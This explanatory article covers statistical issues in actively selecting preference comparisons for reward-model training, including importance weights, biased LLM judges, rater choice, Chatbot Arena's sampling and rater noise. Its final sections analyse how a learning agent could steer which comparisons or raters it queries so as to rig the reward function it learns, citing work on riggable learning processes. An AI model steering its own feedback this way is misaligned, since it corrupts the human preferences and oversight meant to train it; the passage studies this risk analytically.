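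This solves the four-group example if p never falls below, say, 10%. Among 1,000 candidates, about 50 belong to group 2. The algorithm asks about at least five of these on average, and their combined weight is about 50, or 5% of the total. Misclassifying group 2 now adds more to the weighted error than misclassifying half of group 3, so with enough labels the algorithm moves the threshold to the right place. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, as long as p stays above some fixed minimum, the method eventually finds the best available model for any data, even when no model fits perfectly.

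If p is zero for a comparison, the developer can't correct for its absence by reweighting, because there is no answer to weight. Most of the selection rules described earlier take only the top-ranked candidates, so p is zero for everything below the cut-off. To avoid this, a rule can turn its ranking into probabilities, giving every comparison some chance of selection and higher-ranked ones a greater chance, or it can draw a fixed share of comparisons at random.

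Very small selection probabilities cause a different problem, because a comparison selected with a probability of 1% counts 100 times, and so does any mistake the rater makes on it. In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, Van Tulder and Loog (2022) constructed a dataset with a ring of scattered outliers around two dense clusters. One type of model did consistently worse when trained on weighted, actively selected samples than on random ones, often because a single heavily weighted outlier had distorted it. The researchers had to tune the dataset carefully to produce this effect, so it may be uncommon.

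Their more general objection is that weights restore the right proportions without supplying the missing detail. If a rule selects only three cooking prompts, each can be given a weight of 100, but the learner still has just three answers about cooking. Those may be enough for the model that chose them, but a different model might need more and could learn better from a random sample. Van Tulder and Loog argue that no active method can avoid this for every possible model, because any method that saves labels has to under-sample something. In their experiments, reusing one model's chosen labels to train another worked for some datasets and pairs of models but not for others. This matters to a company that keeps its comparisons and trains next year's reward model on them.

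### When the correction makes a model worse

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, adapted importance weights to a fixed pool from which the learner never picks the same item twice. The pool shrinks with each choice, so 1/p is no longer the right weight. For a pool of N items and a total of M labels, the weight of the m-th label is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

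where q is the probability with which the rule picked that item at that step. If the rule picks at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Suppose the pool has 1,000 items and the developer can afford 100 labels. If the first item was ten times as likely to be picked as under random selection, its weight is about 0.19. If it was a tenth as likely, its weight is about 9.1.

The weights removed the bias from estimates of a fixed model's error, as the theory predicts. Farquhar and colleagues then used them in training, where they helped when fitting a straight line to curved data. Without the weights, the unusual points that the rule had over-sampled pulled the line away from most of the data.

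For neural networks that classified images, training with the weights usually made the results slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two opposing biases. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error is too low an estimate of its error on new examples. Active selection favours difficult examples, which pushes the estimate up. When the two biases are similar in size, they partly cancel, so correcting only the selection bias leaves the other in full. A straight line has little capacity to overfit, so nearly all of its bias comes from selection.

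A reward model built on a language model has far more parameters than labels, so it is more like the neural networks than the straight line. But the main network in these experiments had only about 80,000 parameters, and none of the tests involved preferences, so it's uncertain whether the finding applies to reward models. A helpful bias in training also can't make up for a kind of prompt that the rule never selects.

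The case for weights is stronger when developers are measuring how well a finished model works. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weights for this purpose because the model is no longer fitting the data, so the selection bias has no overfitting to offset. A developer could reasonably train on the selected comparisons without weights but use them to report the model's accuracy.

### Tests on preference data

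*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) tests selection on real human preferences, for systems that choose which language model should answer a prompt. On a set of comparisons called MT-Bench, adaptive selection reached nearly 80% accuracy after 100 rounds, while uniform selection did only slightly better than guessing. Accuracy was about the same on the training comparisons and on separate test comparisons, so training on the selected data did generalise. But the test comparisons came from the same benchmark, so this is weak evidence about kinds of prompts the benchmark lacks.

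The other paper, *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), identifies one way that changing the mix of comparisons can do harm. It considers a language model that judges comparisons alongside human raters. The model's errors may cancel out across an ordinary mix of prompts but stop cancelling when a selection rule changes the mix.

Suppose the judge picks the longer answer 10 percentage points too often on coding prompts and 10 points too rarely on essay prompts. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero. If the rule selects 80% coding prompts, the average becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points in favour of longer answers, and the reward model may overestimate how much people like them. Checking the judge's average error against humans on the original equal mix would not reveal this.

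Du and colleagues' solution is to select comparisons that help separate human preferences from the judge's quirks. They subtract from the usual Fisher information the part that the judge's errors could equally well explain. With one parameter for human preferences and one for the judge's bias, the remaining information is

A − C²/D,

where A is the information about human preferences, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. If A is 10, D is 9 and C is 6, only 6 of the 10 units remain. The method also gives priority to errors in the reward model that would change what the language model writes.

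Du and colleagues tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, with 17 different judges. They measured regret, here an estimate of how far the resulting language model would fall short of one trained on the true human preferences. Average regret was 29.1% lower than with a similar design that ignored the overlap. Both designs corrected for the judge's bias when fitting the reward model, so the improvement came from the choice of comparisons. The method needs a good description of how the judge differs from people, and they show that errors in this description can reverse the advantage.

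### When rare cases deserve more labels

If mistakes on a rare kind of prompt are much more harmful than mistakes on common ones, a developer may want the target distribution to give that kind more weight than its share of the prompts people write.

In the example of the 1,000 labels, the reward model is wrong on 10% of ordinary comparisons and 40% of rare ones. Suppose the rare prompts ask about drug doses, and a mistake on one does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. Of every 100 prompts in real use, 99 are ordinary and 1 is rare, so ordinary mistakes do 99 × 0.1 × 1 = 9.9 units of harm and rare mistakes do 1 × 0.4 × 100 = 40. The rare prompts account for about 80% of the harm, so 89.7% agreement would be a misleading summary of how safe the model is.

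Over-sampling also makes estimates for these cases much more precise. A random sample of 1,000 comparisons would include about ten rare ones. If the true agreement rate is 60%, an estimate based on ten answers has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. With 400 answers, the standard error is about 2.5 points.

A rule that selects comparisons by uncertainty doesn't account for how much harm a mistake could do. It may pick comparisons about drug doses because they are unusual, and it may pick garbled text and obscure word games for the same reason. If the learner is confident about doses, the rule may not pick them at all. A developer who cares about particular rare cases therefore needs to build that priority into the selection process, for example by reserving labels for those cases or including the potential harm from mistakes in the selection score.

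### Whose preferences does the learner collect?

A system that chooses raters as well as comparisons can also misrepresent people. In their 2026 statistical review of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe the general form of the selection rule, which scores every combination of comparison and rater and picks the one expected to be most informative.

A rater's reliability, β, is the number that multiplies the score difference. One answer from that rater carries β²p(1 − p) units of information about the difference. For a near-tie, p(1 − p) is about 0.25, so a rater with a reliability of 2 provides about 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit, and a rater with a reliability of 0.5 provides about 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.06. A rule that only maximises information would select the first rater, whose answer carries 16 times as much.

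This is sensible if the second rater is careless, but not if that rater has different values, and you can't tell which from a reliability number. Suppose 70% of users choose a concise answer over a detailed one 90% of the time, while the other 30% choose it only 20% of the time. Across all users, the concise answer wins 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69% of the time. If the rule sends 95% of its questions to the majority because they seem more reliable, the concise answer wins 86.5% of the collected comparisons. The learner then becomes more confident in the concise answer than users' overall preferences justify.

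Importance weights could bring the figure back to 69%. Answers from the majority would get a weight of 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, and answers from the minority would get a weight of 0.3/0.05, or 6. To calculate these weights, the developer has to know which group each rater belongs to and how large each group is among the intended users. The estimate of the minority's preferences would still be based on very few answers.

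A more detailed model of raters could reduce the problem. Liu and colleagues review models in which the scores themselves vary with information about the rater. If each person or group has separate scores, the model doesn't have to treat disagreement as carelessness. The effect on selection might even reverse, since estimates would be most uncertain for the people asked least, and a selection rule could over-sample unusual tastes.

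The developer has to choose what the learner should estimate before the selection rule can pick suitable raters. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets, including the average preference of a population, the preferences of a subgroup, separate preferences for each person, and a compromise that is robust to disagreement. A rater who is highly informative about one of these may reveal little about another. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical difficulty.

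### How Chatbot Arena chooses its comparisons

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses both adaptive selection and importance weights with live raters. A visitor types a prompt of their choice, the website picks two language models to answer it anonymously, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The website uses the votes to rank the models.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a rule that favours the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. The probability of picking a pair is proportional to

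√(variance / n) − √(variance / (n + 1)),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400. When calculating the scores, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's contribution by the probability of picking that pair. The scores then reflect a mix in which every pair of models is equally common.

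In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates against each other to a given precision, compared with 6,800 when pairs were chosen at random. For the overall scores, it needed only about 5% fewer votes, 16,400 instead of 17,200.

The choice of pairs has become contentious. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the website, points out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes unbiased sampling. LMArena's earlier *Leaderboard Policy* had given the ten highest-ranked models a sampling weight of 3. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give visitors a better experience. According to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it typically samples public models uniformly but samples new and leading models more often. The policy states that reweighting keeps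 the scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities are.

That is a reasonable claim about the mix of pairs, provided every pair has some chance of selection. But the mix can still affect the scores when votes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts. They suggest that people comparing near-copies focus on the few details that differ. The scores therefore depend partly on how many such pairs the data include. Giving every pair equal weight is a clear standard, but a company still changes the mix when it adds several versions of one model.

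Reweighting pairs also doesn't make the prompts more representative. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b on small sets of prompts, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on recommending films, so the scores could change if visitors' questions changed, even if the models didn't. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers, and warned that the prompts might not reflect professional or specialised use.

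The mix of prompts changed in 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the website began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons in March and began counting these votes in May. The new votes brought in longer and harder prompts and more coding. They also favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one the visitor had already been using. Arena added terms to its Bradley–Terry model to correct for these two biases. The terms don't restore the earlier mix of prompts, and it isn't obvious that they should, since the new votes come from conversations that people were already having. Arena would have to decide whose use of language models the ranking should represent before it could weight the prompts as it weights the pairs.

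## Do selected questions change how people judge?

Importance weights can restore the right mix of comparisons, but they can't correct for changes the mix has caused in raters' answers. Selection rules usually assume that one formula, such as Bradley–Terry, links scores to choices in every comparison, however close the two responses are and whatever the rater has just read. This assumption may not hold if close comparisons are harder to judge, if earlier comparisons affect later ones, or if raters draw conclusions from the questions they are asked.

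### Disagreement on near-ties

Some selection rules send raters many near-ties. The rule in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* samples each pair in proportion to p(1 − p), so a pair with p = 0.5 comes up about 2.8 times as often as one with p = 0.9.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will disagree more on close pairs, up to a 50–50 split for a tie. It fails only if raters' answers are noisier than predicted.

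*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two AI responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 cases (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

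With so few repeats, the difference could be due to chance, and it is also compatible with Bradley–Terry. A rater who chooses one response with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Ignoring ties, the two agreement rates correspond to p = 0.85 and p = 0.71, or score differences of about 1.7 and 0.9.

Much of the disagreement between people who compare AI answers is about whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. In 63% of their disagreements, one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one, with an average kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For comparison, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 for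 two large datasets of preferences between AI responses.

If the interface doesn't offer a tie, a rater who sees no difference must still pick one option, and the learner can't distinguish that pick from a real preference. Language models that stand in for raters have the same problem. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o, asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, picked whichever option came first, and it interprets such answers as expressing indifference. Randomizing the order of the options turns this effect into noise, while a fixed order would turn it into a consistent bias.

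### Are people more careless on hard questions?

Hauser and Toubia provide more direct evidence that balanced questions can produce noisier answers, because graded answers let them estimate the size of people's errors. In their laptop-bag experiment, errors were 16% larger with the balanced adaptive questions than with the fixed set, a statistically significant difference. If the figure refers to the standard deviation of the errors, the adaptive method would need about 35% more answers to reach the same precision.

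Many market researchers had expected the opposite. Hauser and Toubia cite earlier suggestions that people find difficult pairs more interesting, and that they make fewer mistakes on balanced choices because they spend more time on them. The second suggestion concerns simple choices like those in RLHF. The 16% figure comes from graded answers, so it may not apply to reward models.

People seem to spend more time on close comparisons. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, showed 1,854 people 15 pairs of synthetic social media posts each and asked which post was more likely to violate a policy on hate speech. They took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur. If near-ties between AI responses took that much longer than other pairs, a rule that sent raters only near-ties would need about 24% fewer labels to keep total working time the same.

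It's less clear whether the extra time improves the answers. Davidson's task had no correct answers to check against. In the geography essay trial, Whitehouse and Pollitt found that the judges who took longest tended to agree least with the others (a correlation of 0.60 between time and inconsistency), and suggest that the slow judges may have been using different criteria. But this finding compares slow judges with fast ones and doesn't show how judgments differ between hard and easy pairs.

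Evidence is mixed on whether response times can identify difficult comparisons. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), scoring decisions that split three annotators took nearly a full standard deviation longer than unanimous ones. In *ResponseRank* (2025), Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues used comparisons of AI responses by 227 crowdworkers to train reward models that accounted for how strong each preference seemed. Response time was not a useful sign of strength, possibly because the workers also had to fill in ratings and justifications. Using agreement among raters instead raised a benchmark score by 3 percentage points over standard training. However, measuring agreement takes several answers to each comparison (four in this dataset), which uses up some of the labels that a selection rule is meant to save.

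### How random answers reduce information

Consider a rater who answers a near-tie at random 40% of the time and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. If the model gives response A a probability p, the rater picks A with probability

P = 0.6p + 0.2.

The random answers don't depend on the scores, so a small change in the score difference now moves the rater's probability only 60% as far. Fisher information is the square of that movement, per unit of score difference, divided by the variance of the answer:

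(0.6 × p(1 − p))² / (P(1 − P)).

When p = 0.5, P is also 0.5, and each answer provides 0.15²/0.25 = 0.09 units of information. Without the random answers, it would provide 0.25. Because of this 64% loss, the learner needs about 2.8 times as many answers to learn the same amount. An attentive answer to an easy pair with p = 0.9 also provides 0.09 units, but a rule that ignores random answering would score the near-tie almost three times as high.

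The best question may then lie somewhere between a near-tie and an obvious choice. In this illustration, random answering becomes rarer as the choice becomes easier:

| Bradley–Terry probability | Information if always attentive | Share answered at random | Actual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 40% | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 30% | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 20% | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 10% | 0.12 |
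| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0% | 0.09 |

The calculation treats the share of random answers as known for each pair. In practice, a learner would have to estimate it.

A learner that doesn't know about the random answers also becomes too confident. In the earlier tax example, half of an ensemble gave one explanation a 90% chance of winning and the other half gave it 10%. If raters answer at random 40% of the time, those chances become 74% and 26%, and the expected information gain falls from 0.53 bits to 0.17. After one answer, the learner would be 90% confident in the half that predicted it, when it should be only 74% confident.

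### Asking easier questions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, designed a selection rule that accounts for how easily a person can answer. They describe a household robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. Under a popular rule called volume removal, designed to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, the robot might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The answer would divide the range in half, but nobody could see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same movement twice is an optimal question under this rule.

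They propose maximising expected information gain instead. This measure, used in the tax example, favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can easily give.

Fifteen people took part in two simulations, one of driving and one of a robot tossing objects into baskets, and 12 people used a real robot. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by the information-gain rule and half by the other rule, and rated how easy each one was on a seven-point scale. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. In both simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

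The human studies compared information gain only with volume removal. In experiments with simulated users, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. It also depends on its model of how people answer. A Bradley–Terry model accounts for people finding near-ties hard, but not for the possibility that they sometimes answer at random.

One remedy is to let people say that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues add a threshold, δ, to the Bradley–Terry formula, and a larger δ makes "about equal" answers more likely. At their setting of δ = 1, a person who values both options equally gives this answer 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If the options' scores differ by 3, the "about equal" share falls to 10%. Allowing this answer consistently reduced wrong answers in their simulations, and it gives the learner information about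 small gaps that it would not get from a forced choice.

They also subtract a penalty for asking each question from its expected information, and stop when no remaining question provides enough information to outweigh its penalty. If the penalty is 0.2 bits, the tax question is worth asking when raters are attentive (0.53 bits) but not when they answer at random 40% of the time (0.17 bits).

More recent methods follow similar ideas. *Beyond Labels* (2026) uses an information-gain rule to avoid questions whose uncertainty comes mostly from noise in people's answers, such as whether to label the neutral word "table" as positive or negative. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which personalises vibration feedback, asks people how confident they are in each comparison and adjusts how much it counts accordingly. This measures difficulty directly, but it relies on people judging their own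 confidence well.

### Can two options be too different?

Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also answer unreliably when two options have too little in common. They represent the options and the person's ideal as points in space, and assume that people judge distances from their ideal less precisely as those distances grow. If a and b are the squared distances from the ideal to options A and B, the probability of choosing A is

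1 / (1 + exp(−(b − a) / (σ√(a² + b²)))),

where σ sets the amount of noise.

For example, a learner might be trying to find out how sweet someone likes a drink. Its current guess is 0 on some scale, but the person's ideal is 1. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives these results for three pairs of drinks centred on the guess:

| Sweetness of the two drinks | Chance of picking the one closer to the ideal |
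|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 63% |
| −1 and 1 | 88% |
| −10 and 10 | 63% |

The first two drinks taste almost the same, and the last two are both far from what the person wants. Nadagouda and colleagues' rule therefore favours a moderate distance. In a more common version of the model, with constant noise, the most distant pair would be the easiest to answer.

The rule did well on synthetic data and a simulated robot. On existing preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, a version of it performed about as well as a slower method that evaluates every candidate. But none of these experiments tested whether people find very different options hard to compare. In Davidson's study, people judged the most different pairs fastest, such as a post with a racist slur and one without any slur. Those posts differed greatly on the one thing participants had to judge. Choosing between a poem and a recipe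 might be harder, because no single criterion covers both.

### Fatigue, order and contrast

A rule that selects unusual cases can send a rater many of them in a row. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024) shows that the order in which people see items can systematically change how they label them. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts, they became more sensitive to objectivity and tended to rate the next text as less subjective. This is a contrast effect, where a case seems different because of what came before it.

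Disturbing material can also be tiring. A crowdworker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) could keep going on other tasks but had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for signs of fatigue in the labels. As three annotators labeled successive batches of text, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9. Long runs became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. The paper interprets this as annotators labeling without much thought, but runs would also lengthen if later batches contained more texts of the same kind.

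Other studies found little change over time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled whether sentences in research papers were annoying. One gave 61 of 80 repeated items the same label as before, and the other gave 67. The few changes to and from "annoying" were roughly balanced. One annotator used "annoying" more often in the second batch, which they labelled on a different day.

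*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a task closer to RLHF. Seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words. The overall median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, and people showed no sign of rushing as they went on, though their judgments may still have become less careful.

Comparisons should protect against some of these effects. If a run of bad responses makes a rater stricter, so they mark both responses in the next pair down by one point, the score difference doesn't change. But a shift in what the rater cares about would change it. Suppose response A scores 1 point higher for accuracy and response B scores 0.5 points higher for politeness. A's overall lead of 0.5 points gives it a 62% chance of winning. If a series of rude responses makes the rater count politeness double, the lead disappears and A's chance falls to 50%. A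 rule that favours near-ties could then select more comparisons of this kind, prolonging the series that caused the shift.

Random ordering gives different raters different sequences, so order effects partly average out. They may average out less if an adaptive system sends all raters similar comparisons at the same stage of training.

The sequence of pairs can also link one judgment to the next. From the fourth round of Whitehouse and Pollitt's trial, each new pair kept one essay from the previous pair. This reduced reading, but a judge who had just preferred an essay then had to compare it again. The statistical model assumed the two judgments were independent, and the trial didn't test this assumption.

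Human studies that measure contrast effects in comparisons of AI responses are hard to find. The evidence for order effects comes mainly from tasks where people label one item at a time, so the size of these effects in RLHF is unknown.

### What raters infer from the questions

People may also treat a question as information about the learner. In Bıyık and colleagues' example, the robot asks someone to compare speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second before it has learned anything. That person could reasonably conclude that the robot had settled on about 5 metres per second and only needed to fine-tune it. Someone who wanted it to move at 1 metre per second might then assume that they had no say in the decision, or that there was a good reason for the higher speed.

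A reward model's choice of comparisons could affect how raters judge. If the responses in most comparisons differ in politeness, raters may infer that the developer considers politeness especially important and give it more weight. Or they may think their earlier answers were wrong and change them. The model would record either reaction as a preference about the responses.

These inferences could also be useful. A rater who is repeatedly asked to compare long and short answers to emergencies may realise that the learner hasn't learned that brevity matters there. A single written remark could then be more informative than many further choices. Raters would need a place to write it, such as the optional notes that participants could add in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

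There is little direct evidence of what people infer about a learner's knowledge from the questions it asks. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier findings that robots can frustrate people by asking difficult questions, and that people want to be able to express uncertainty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites survey research showing that earlier questions influence answers to later ones. None of these findings is about what people think a learner knows.

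Bıyık and colleagues' experiment wasn't designed to measure what people infer from the questions they are asked. They mixed questions from the two rules at random so that participants wouldn't know which rule had produced a question. This made the ratings of difficulty fairer, but it meant that nobody answered a long series of questions from one rule, as a rater would in a deployed system. To measure what people infer, researchers could give each group questions from a different rule and then ask what the group thought the learner already knew.

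## When can a learner gain by steering the answers?

Questions can change raters' answers even when the learner has nothing to gain from the change. A rule that maximises expected information gain doesn't favour one answer over the other. In the tax example, either answer removes the same amount of uncertainty.

A learner may gain by steering the answers if its own reward depends on the preferences it learns. Suppose a language model can earn 10 points if the finished reward model favours confident answers, but only 1 point if it favours careful ones. If the language model also influences which comparisons humans judge, it gains nine points by choosing ones that produce the first result rather than the second. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents of this kind, which learn a reward function while pursuing it. Whether such an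 agent can gain by steering depends on how it turns answers into beliefs.

### Why a consistent learner can't expect to move its own beliefs

Suppose a learner assigns a 30% probability to the claim that people prefer confident answers. In one possible comparison, a rater would pick the confident response 80% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. The overall chance that the rater picks the confident response is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 52%. By Bayes' rule, that choice would raise the learner's probability for the claim to 0.24/0.52, or about 46%, and the opposite choice would lower it to 0.06/0.48, or 12.5%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each choice, is 0.52 × (0.24/0.52) + 0.48 × (0.06/0.48) = 30%, the same as the learner's initial probability.

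This is true of any question. The weighted average is the sum of P(answer) × P(claim | answer) over the possible answers. Each term is the probability that the claim is true and the rater gives that answer, so the terms add up to the probability that the claim is true.

A leading question doesn't get round this. If raters would pick the confident response 95% of the time when the claim is true and 90% when it is false, the learner will very likely get the answer it favours. But that answer raises its belief in the claim only from 30% to 31%, while the rarer opposite answer lowers it to 18%.

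Salow makes the same argument about people in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*. Someone who would like to doubt evolution might choose a creationist book over a biology textbook. But because they know the book is biased, they already expect it to contain facts that are awkward for evolution, so it gives them evidence against evolution only if those facts are more awkward than expected. Salow sets aside people who exploit their own known irrationality or who expect to forget how they set up the inquiry.

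### What an agent can still gain

Even when the average belief is fixed, the decisions that depend on it can change. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report the result honestly. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. An investigation that revealed the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time.

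The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of innocent ones. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of defendants, and half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge's average belief is still 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, but the conviction rate has doubled, even though the judge knows the prosecutor's aim. A developer who releases a model once its estimated quality passes a threshold is in a similar position to the judge.

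The averaging argument also applies only to a learner's expectations about its own beliefs. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* gives a condition under which one agent expects new evidence to bring another's belief between their two starting beliefs. This matters for a system with separate language and reward models. If the language model's predictions imply a 90% chance that raters prefer confident answers and the reward model gives 50%, then by the language model's estimate, a question that settles the matter should move the reward model to 90% on average, and less informative questions would move it less. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that someone whose beliefs differ from another person's can influence that person's behaviour by controlling how informative an experiment is.

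This could be harmless, since the reward model would be moving towards a better-informed estimate. The danger is that an agent could ask informative questions where it expects favourable answers and uninformative ones elsewhere.

### How the averaging argument fails

If a reward model is wrong about how raters choose, an agent can shift even the average of the reward model's belief. Suppose the reward model gives a 50% probability to the claim that people prefer confident answers, and assumes that every rater's choice reflects the true preference 90% of the time. In one set of comparisons, the confident response is also much longer, and raters pick the longer response 90% of the time whatever they think of confidence. After one of these comparisons, the reward model's belief rises to 90% with probability 0.9 and falls to 10% with probability 0.1, for an average of 82%. With a correct model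 of the rater, the belief would have stayed at 50%, because the raters' choices contain no information about whether people prefer confident answers. An agent that knows about the length effect can gain by choosing these comparisons.

Questions can also change the facts they are supposed to reveal. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the work of Armstrong and colleagues, gives the example of an agent whose goal depends on which side of a coin is showing. If the agent looks at the coin, it learns its goal but can't influence it. If it sets the coin to heads or tails itself, it chooses the goal, even though it still starts with a prior belief and updates on what it sees. A comparison that leads a rater to care more about politeness would be similar to setting the coin.

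Raters who disagree provide another opening, because the agent can choose whom to ask.

### Asking a parent about a career

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. The child can earn 10 points with the banker goal and 1 point with the doctor goal.

Their definitions concern the learning process, the rule that assigns probabilities to possible reward functions given a complete history of the agent's actions and observations.

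- A process is **unriggable** if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. This has to hold from the start and after any partial history. The expectation is an average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities.
- A process is **riggable** if the agent's policy can change this expectation.
- A process is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's history serves only as evidence about those facts.

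In symbols, a process is uninfluenceable if some fixed rule P(R | μ), which links environments μ to reward functions R, satisfies

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history),

where the sum runs over all possible environments. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

The child's rule of adopting the first answer can fall under any of these definitions, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

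| Child's belief | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
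| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child learns the same fact from either one. But if they disagree and the child already knows what each will say, asking teaches the child nothing, and choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a goal.

In the middle case, neither parent is more likely than the other to say "banker", so the child can't change the expected goal. But the process is still influenceable. One of the four possibilities is that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child treats either parent's answer as certain, so if the right goal were a fact about the environment, it would have to be both banker and doctor, which is impossible.

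An agent can exploit a process like this without changing the average. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals but not the sides. Whether or not it swaps, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white. But if it swaps, its goal is always for its opponent to win, which is much easier because it can lose on purpose.

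Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable process, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The equivalent process can be odd. In one version for the child with four equally likely combinations, when both parents would answer "banker", the correct goal is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

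### Accepting a worse result under every goal

A riggable learning process can lead an agent to sacrifice points to steer what it learns. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 point whichever goal the child adopts.

| | Score under the banker goal | Score under the doctor goal |
|---|---|---|
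| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Under either goal, the child scores one point more by asking the father. But the child's choice of parent also determines the goal. Asking the mother leads to the banker goal and a score of 9, while asking the father leads to the doctor goal and a score of 1. A child who maximises the final score therefore asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes its expected score under an unriggable process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every possible goal. For any riggable process, they show that some reassignment of the reward functions would lead the agent to make such a choice.

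A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives an example in which an agent can give someone heroin or first ask whether they want it. If it gives them the drug, it sees their ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns a reward function that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking. Asking is the better action under both reward functions, but the agent gives the heroin because it scores each action by the reward function it would learn from taking it, which gives 5 for heroin and 1 for asking.

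### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated grid of 12 squares. The father was one square west of the agent's starting position and the mother two squares east. Money lay directly north and a stethoscope directly south. Reaching the money gave a reward of 10 under the banker goal, reaching the stethoscope gave a reward of 1 under the doctor goal, and each move subtracted 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent had a goal that was half banker and half doctor.

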